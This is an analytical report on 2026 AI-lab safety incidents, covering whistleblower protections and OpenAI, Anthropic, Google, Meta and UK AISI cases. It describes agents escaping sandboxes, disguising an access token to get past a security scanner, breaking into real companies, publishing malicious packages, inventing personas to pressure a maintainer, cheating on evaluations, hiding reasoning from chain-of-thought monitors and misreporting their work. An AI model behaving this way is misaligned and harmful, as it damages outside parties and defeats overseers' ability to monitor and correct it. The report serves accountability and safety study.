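The two employees went straight to executives. This is the quickest way to reach someone who can stop a test, but those executives may also be responsible for a release that stopping the test would delay. An internal safety channel can avoid that conflict if the people who read its reports are independent of the product teams and have the power to act. Pusateri did not describe how OpenAI's channels work.

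OpenAI's board oversees the executives and has a Safety and Security Committee, which the company authorized in 2024 to delay a release. In 2023, after a hacker had taken details of the GPT-4 model, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo with some directors about the danger of Chinese infiltration. The Times does not say whether the two employees contacted the board.

Outside the company, an employee can go to a regulator, an attorney general or a member of Congress. These officials can demand documents and answers, but they are unlikely to act within the few days a test may last. Press coverage can put pressure on a company faster, but talking to reporters is riskier for the employee.

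*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

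Whistleblower laws mainly prohibit an employer from punishing a person who gives a warning, but they do not generally require the employer to heed the warning. The Times does not report that OpenAI punished the two employees, so even a perfect law of this kind might not have changed the outcome.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues see the case as part of a pattern, but there is not enough public information to determine who is right.

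### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for taking a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

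Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. The final text protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which large developers must report to the state. A specialist in model testing probably qualifies, but an engineer on another team who happens to find the same problem may not.

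The Times does not give the two employees' jobs, so their eligibility is uncertain. They would also struggle to argue that poor monitoring of a test was a specific and catastrophic danger, since even the Hugging Face breach seems to have fallen far short of that threshold. Their argument would be better under the other ground, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If OpenAI's framework promised monitoring that the tests lacked, the emails reported a breach of the law. This assumes the employees wrote in 2026, since SB 53 was not yet in force in 2025.

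SB 53 contains one remedy for a warning that managers set aside. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If the two employees had used that channel for a qualifying concern, the directors should have heard about it within about three months.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

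No federal statute yet specifically protects whistleblowers at AI companies. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else working for the employer who appears to have authority to deal with the problem. An outside director arguably does not work for the company, so a letter sent directly to a board committee might be less protected.

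Under the bill, an employee who proved retaliation would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. Senior AI staff, however, may lose more in equity than in pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but want it to mention equity explicitly because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares.

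Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chair of the Senate committee that has the bill to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so if the bill lapses, its sponsors may have to reintroduce it under new leadership.

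If the bill had been law, the two employees would have met its conditions on who may report and to whom. But the bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as a lapse through which somebody could acquire advanced AI technology, for instance by theft. An agent breaking out of a test does not fit that definition. However, the Times's summary of the emails mentions securing the models, so this ground might apply if the employees also feared theft.

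The bill also covers violations of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A general complaint about monitoring may not be specific enough. Gitau and colleagues object to requiring a failure to respond, because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the employer could point to any step it took, however cosmetic. If the Times's sources are right, OpenAI took no such step. But the executives had not yet answered when the employees first wrote, so there may not yet have been any failure for them to report.

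The employees would not have needed to be correct. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, explains that the bill requires good faith, not proof that anyone broke a law. Under the bill's text, the belief must also be reasonable. On balance, they would have had an arguable case, and a considerably stronger one if they had described what a particular agent was doing. The bill would thus protect warnings about an agent that is already misbehaving more firmly than warnings made while there is still time to improve the monitoring.

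Most outside testers would get no protection. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at independent evaluation organizations are neither employees nor contractors of the laboratory whose model they test. METR's staff, who read OpenAI's transcripts in August without charging a fee, would probably be unprotected for this reason.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects employees who go to the press, so the two employees who spoke to the Times without authorization did so unprotected. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when reporting through other channels has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The two employees say they had already gone to their own executives, so that amendment might have covered them if the danger they described met the bill's definition.

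## Models restored, released, paused or shelved after known misbehaviour

Between June and November 2026, OpenAI made decisions about several models whose misbehaviour it had already recorded. It returned one to limited internal use, released others to the public, paused training and cancelled one launch. In these cases the warnings had reached people with the authority to act, which leaves the question of whether the evidence justified their decisions.

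### The long-horizon model

OpenAI built an internal model to work alone on hard problems for very long periods, and around May it announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model often kept trying when a sandbox got in its way, whereas earlier models usually gave up, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

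In one evaluation the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and published its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been harmed, but the company permanently lost control of unpublished research.

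In another task the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the test. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained an access token, so the model disguised the token to get past the scanner. It explained this to the user and in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, since each step can look harmless on its own.

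The company paused internal access and made four changes. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. After a pause, the user, who knows the task best but also wants it finished, decides whether the work should continue.

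OpenAI based the restart mainly on a test that recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no numbers. It also notes that the model did not necessarily try the same thing the second time, so the comparison is rough.

OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, which seems lenient. In one example, after a resource it had been using disappeared, the model began exploring its user's other machines and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and did no damage only because the command timed out.

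By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks without any serious evasion that OpenAI had noticed. That record was probably enough to justify a small, monitored deployment that staff could pause again. OpenAI's bigger failure was not applying the lesson elsewhere. By early July it knew that a persistent model would look for holes in its sandbox, and it had built a monitor to catch this, but it resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July without such monitoring. OpenAI later explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs because it considered them the riskiest.

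### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners on 26 June and to the public on 9 July. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported on the first day that OpenAI, in its safety report on the model (the system card), acknowledged cheating and fabrication.

METR (2026) published its own evaluation that day. It had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

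| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The misbehaviour made it harder to measure what Sol could do, and METR had to rely more on OpenAI's own evidence.

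METR also noted that Sol had "overt undesirable propensities", including concealing misbehaviour. It found it partly reassuring that OpenAI could detect and report such faults, because OpenAI would then probably detect worse ones too. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model might have learned to hide them. The argument is reasonable, but it covers only OpenAI's ability to notice misbehaviour, and OpenAI's handling of the alert the next day showed that noticing it was not enough.

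METR also could not approve or block the release. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. On the day of the public release, agents in OpenAI's tests broke into an outside system for the first time. Sol turned out to be one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether the people who approved the release knew about the 27 June alert or the compromised package store.

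The release itself did not cause the breach, since the agents were running in internal tests and would have been whether or not OpenAI had put Sol on sale. But the people approving the release had no measure of how the model behaved without safeguards when it faced a nearly impossible task. OpenAI later built one from the hardest ExploitGym problems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of those tests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

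### The August pauses

OpenAI slowed its work for two reasons. The first was the Hugging Face breach, which had shown how its agents would behave. The second was a forecast about the capabilities of its next flagship model, Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

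OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. "Pause" covered several different things, however:

| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|
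| Use of frontier models on research clusters with code execution or internet tools, after the breach | Case by case, with many Astra workloads still paused on 18 August | Stronger isolation for each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
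| Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models, after 20 September | 1 October | Repairs, no internet access, better monitoring and shutdown |

Reinforcement learning was a sensible stage to pause because OpenAI's agents had sometimes earned rewards for breaking out of their limits during this scored training.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, and did not answer questions from Shepparton News and others about when it had begun. Some research and training continued throughout. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough to continue.

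OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. If a top-priority alert arrives and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof from 27 June, when responders had, in effect, needed a reason to stop.

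### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later to a limited set of organizations, with ChatGPT's paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers got its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

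OpenAI supported the release with evidence that Astra was more capable than Sol but better behaved. In tests designed to trick the model into complying with forbidden cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra never targeted the infrastructure in the tests built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, whereas Sol had done so more than half the time. It also never tried to get around a rejection from auto-review, the second model that checks risky actions. OpenAI added automatic monitoring that can stop a customer's task if the model appears to be doing something unauthorized.

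Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorized supply-chain attack in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target depends on. AISI stressed that the tests involved no real systems.

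Both sets of results can be true. Some of the gap may reflect skill, since a more capable model can complete attacks that a weaker one would fail at, but that doesn't make the attacks less dangerous. OpenAI had also built its own test around the failure it had just had, and a model that avoids that failure may still misbehave in other situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, already has a section on AISI's alignment tests, so OpenAI probably knew at least some of the findings when it released the model.

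The stronger objection is to OpenAI's heavy reliance on chain-of-thought monitoring. AISI found that Astra could, without writing down any reasoning, solve mathematics problems that take an expert about half an hour. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that the model can also manipulate its written reasoning to hide incriminating information, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects that someone is watching. OpenAI concedes that this kind of control makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of alignment. Tomek Korbak, one of its safety researchers, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

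### The incident of 20 September

Twenty-three days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent in training found another way to get online. OpenAI meant the research model to work offline, but it exploited a configuration error in the network filtering to consult a public chatbot. A monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint.

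Detection worked well. The stop was faster than on 19 July, but still slow if the alert had the highest priority and OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied.

This time OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. That was a broad response to one agent talking to one chatbot, but it was justified because the agent had got past sandbox defences that OpenAI had spent two months strengthening and had just declared fixed.

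Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that agents had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with one another across barriers. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, so finding it also helped people outside OpenAI.

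OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while also hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that its monitors would detect, in which case someone would still need to act quickly.

OpenAI gave these details on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

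### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it told users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model inaccurately described what it had done.

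Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become less prone to "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete) but worse at staying within its limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. The long-horizon model had shown the same pattern in the spring or early summer, in which the persistence that customers pay for also leads an agent to look for a way around a barrier.

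Cancelling the release shortly before its annual developer conference was a sacrifice for OpenAI, though a smaller one than abandoning the technology. OpenAI kept the base model for later versions and planned to train it to behave better, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

OpenAI's exact standard for release is unclear. It released Sol, although Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Either the company had become stricter after July or GPT-6.1 Astra was considerably worse, and the press accounts contain no scores that would show which.

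Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents it as the successor to the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the new model's system card, notes OpenAI's admission that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though the new model may well have been better than the cancelled one.

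OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose its value where it matters most, although he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular escape attempts.

### What publishing a fault achieves

Describing a fault in a system card does not change the model. OpenAI admitted Sol's cheating on 26 June, but the admission did not make Sol cheat any less on 10 July. Any direct reduction in risk depends on what people do with the information.

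Customers can act on a disclosure of misbehaviour if it is specific. A company that knows GPT-6.2 Astra tends to leave obstacles out of its reports can check whether the work is finished before relying on one. An admission that a model has sometimes cheated is less useful, because the customer can't tell from it when to be suspicious. The Astra card is also more than seventy pages long, and most users will at best see a news story about it.

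An escaped agent may harm people who are not users. Hugging Face could have read everything about Sol's cheating without learning that OpenAI was about to run thousands of agents with their safeguards off. To protect a third party, OpenAI would have had to control the agents better or warn that party directly.

Publishing a fault proves that the company knew of it by the date of publication. Like an employee's general warning, it is little evidence of whether anyone foresaw a particular attack, but a lawyer could still use it. A cautious company might therefore prefer to write less. METR's approach reduces that incentive, because it counted OpenAI's openness about overt faults in the company's favour.

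Two days after Astra's launch, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Readers of the system cards could not know what the company had left out, which is a good reason not to treat a long list of admitted faults as complete.

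### Release with safeguards

The best argument for releasing a flawed model is that withholding it may be worse. On OpenAI's tests, Astra kept to restrictions far more reliably than Sol, so delaying Astra further would have kept customers on Sol. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't address the risk from copies inside the laboratory, which were the source of the Hugging Face breach. Limited use can reveal faults that tests miss, as it did with the long-horizon model, and a capable model can help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

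This argument holds only if the safeguards work. Several of them depend on reading the model's reasoning, which is becoming less reliable as models improve. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and said it would keep adjusting them to reduce this. Some adjustment is sensible, but customers complain about false alarms, while a missed escape may go unnoticed for months, so most of the pressure is to loosen the safeguards.

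According to Engadget, OpenAI wrote in a report on misalignment that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If so, a successor's better behaviour is a weak reason to release it quickly, because each successor is also more capable and its remaining faults can do more damage.

Releasing Astra with restricted cyber capabilities was defensible on the evidence available on 3 September, mainly because Sol was already on the market. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to defend because its predecessor looked safer, at least in how honestly it reported its work and how easily software could monitor it.

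OpenAI set the standard in each of these cases, ran most of the tests and decided whether the model had passed. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He invited Altman, who had called for a slower pace, to join the request.

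## Breaches found late at Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK institute

OpenAI had read its evidence before deciding which models to release, but Anthropic had not read the evidence of several break-ins in the stored transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic began searching the transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found signs of trouble the same day. AISI, Meta and Google acknowledged their own incidents in August and September.

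Most of these dates come from the organizations themselves:

| Case | Act | Detection | Notification of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August or early September | By 9 September |
| Three Claude models breach three organizations | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 27 July for the two that Anthropic could reach |
| Claude submits 20 visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October |
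| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear; Google confirmed it in September |
| Meta's incident | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Meta disclosed it in August |
| Agents at AISI target outsiders | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | GitHub by 4 August |

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

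The breaches at Anthropic happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A contractor called Irregular supplied the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

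Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In four runs, it had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and broke into that company instead. Each time, it eventually recognized that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic reported in July that the model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its September assessment, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records.

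A second model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out the target was real.

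Neither of the organizations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic searched for breaches only because another company had had an accident, and by then the earliest of the three was about three months old. It describes the search as proactive, and it did tell the victims within three days of identifying the breaches. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would have caught the breaches. In an earlier letter, his office had called for a full investigation of Anthropic's culpability (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

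The search also missed a breach, because the AI agent Anthropic had used to go through 141,006 test runs quickly overlooked a batch of transcripts. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, and it led them to a fourth breach, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as severe. It announced the fourth breach on 9 September, a week after Casar had asked whether it could confirm that there were only three.

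The January breach is the most awkward for Anthropic. The same contractor built all four exercises, and the network was open in each when it should have been closed. If anyone had read the January transcript at the time, the two companies could have checked the other exercises before April. The runs behind the four breaches lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching them would have had plenty of time to step in.

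### Anthropic's second explanation

In July Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It also found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

Its alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026), withdraws much of this. The company now thinks the models were reckless and their reasoning was biased, since they chose the interpretation of the evidence that let them continue. It concedes that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements.

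The change rests largely on resampling experiments. Researchers restarted a model partway through the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly went ahead anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The research model, whose restraint had looked encouraging in July, kept attacking in most of its reruns.

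This affects how far the contractor's mistake can excuse Anthropic. If the models had only been misinformed, closing the network would have solved the problem. But a reckless model is dangerous wherever someone runs it without safeguards, and its developer is best able to discover this and tell others. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, including a case in which Mythos Preview, an earlier model, searched for users' credentials. But its checks before release found nothing this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

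The assessment also shows a weakness in chain-of-thought monitoring. Anthropic ran newly built monitors on the old transcripts. The ones that review a session afterwards missed the Mythos 5 breach because the model's reasoning led them to classify the session as a simulation, while the monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic, like OpenAI in its similar claim, tested its own tools on incidents it already knew about.

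### What Anthropic had noticed by the spring

Anthropic had plenty of general warnings in the months before the July search, and it acted on many of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that in February staff saw Mythos Preview writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from tasks that did have one. Staff discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught it the habit.

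By spring Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks a model practises on, with their scoring software) faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating. But human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic suspects that flaws of this kind contributed to the breaches, though it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

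Also in early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company writes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the evaluations had run.

Anthropic took the general danger seriously and spent heavily on it in the same month as the first of the three breaches, so it is hard to accuse of indifference. But it overlooked a specific and fairly obvious weak point. A model running without safeguards is contained only by its environment, as Anthropic had reason to know, and checking that the environment is offline takes very little effort. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it was largely relying on this one layer of defence.

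Unlike with OpenAI's alert of 27 June, nothing published shows that anyone at Anthropic saw one of these agents attacking outsiders and let it continue, but this remains possible. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, including unexpected network traffic, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. According to his second letter, Anthropic's reply did not address this. Anthropic had already said in July that neither firm knew of the misconfiguration, but someone could have seen odd traffic without knowing the cause.

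### Irregular and its other clients

Irregular supplied an environment that Anthropic thought was closed but was connected to the internet. Anthropic supplied the models, removed their safeguards, told Claude something false about the network, and had the transcripts. Either company could have found the fault. Anthropic lists checks that both failed to make, such as testing every route to the internet before starting and reading the logs more thoroughly.

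Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This follows an engineering custom of reviewing accidents without assigning blame, so it should not be read as an admission of sole fault. It is still a sensible rule for a developer, because nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer provides access, and the developer can set conditions for that access. Irregular could see more of its own network than its client could, and it cannot pass responsibility for that network to the client. By the end of July, Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

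A contractor with several clients has a further responsibility, because it may be the only one that can see the same fault recur among them. Google confirmed in September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. Meta's disclosure in August, the lead story of Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, also involved Irregular.

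It is unclear when Google and Irregular each learned of the Gemini breaches, and much of the blame depends on this. Irregular knew by 27 July, when Anthropic notified it, that an exercise meant to be offline had been connected to the internet. The obvious next step was to check the work it had done for other laboratories. If Irregular found the Gemini runs and told Google promptly, Google had known about them for weeks before confirming them publicly. If Irregular did not check, or checked and did not tell Google, it was responsible for most of the delay.

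Google had reason to check its own tests in either case, because on 30 July Anthropic publicly named Irregular and urged other laboratories to review theirs. Any client of Irregular should have been reading its own transcripts by the end of that week.

### The UK institute's open connection

AISI's agents had internet access because AISI gave it to them on purpose, not because a network was misconfigured. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two practice networks, in which it ran seven models a total of 122 times with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, therefore included unsanctioned actions. This rate is a poor guide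 to how often this would happen elsewhere, because some agents reused accounts and material that others had left behind for them.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an outsider being careful.

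AISI discovered the incident when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. As Risky Bulletin points out, this looked strange because the agents already had legitimate access to the internet. An agent that used only its ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. By comparison, OpenAI's responders had taken more than five hours to begin responding on 19 July.

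AISI gives four reasons for what happened. The agents were persistent. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought that a model with alignment training would need that instruction. AISI adds that the faulty prompts only partly explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

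AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The Hugging Face disclosure of 21 July was a good occasion to do so. In AISI's defence, it had four days, OpenAI had published few details, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment, whereas AISI's already had internet access. But that last difference should have worried AISI more, because if agents will break out of a closed environment to attack a company, agents that are already online need closer watching.

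Some suitable precautions would have taken little effort. AISI could have told the agents not to contact or attack anyone outside the exercise, checked that each task had a permitted solution, and assigned someone to watch the runs. It could also have limited which sites the agents could reach, which it evidently knew how to do, because it says it already used such controls in all its other evaluations. Postponing the test for a week would have caused more disruption, though probably not much. AISI does not say whether anyone there discussed the OpenAI disclosure before the runs began.

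Anthropic knew more than AISI. By 24 July it had stopped its own cybersecurity tests and identified all three breaches it announced that month, including one in which Mythos 5, running without safeguards, attacked outsiders to win an exercise. The next day, agents at AISI began attacking outsiders. Most of these agents ran on Mythos 5 in much the same condition. Neither Anthropic's July post nor AISI's report mentions either organisation warning the other.

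If Anthropic did not warn AISI, it missed a real chance to do so. It had little time before the first action on Saturday 25 July, and it was still working out whom its models had harmed. But it notified Irregular and the victims on the Monday, and a call to AISI that day would still have come a day before AISI's own alert. AISI chose the network settings and wrote the instructions, so it bears most of the responsibility. But a developer that lets others run its model without safeguards should tell them quickly when it learns that the model is dangerous in that state.

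### Visa forms and a murder tip

Anthropic searched its records for the most serious incidents first, starting with cybersecurity tests and then looking elsewhere for anything equally bad, before turning to milder cases. That order was reasonable, but it meant some people waited a long time to hear about smaller incidents.

The longest delay involved visa applications to the State Department. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative commentary site PJ Media, cites a department official who dated 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the White House said that Anthropic had discovered its incidents on government systems in late September, so the oldest applications had gone unnoticed for about thirteen months.

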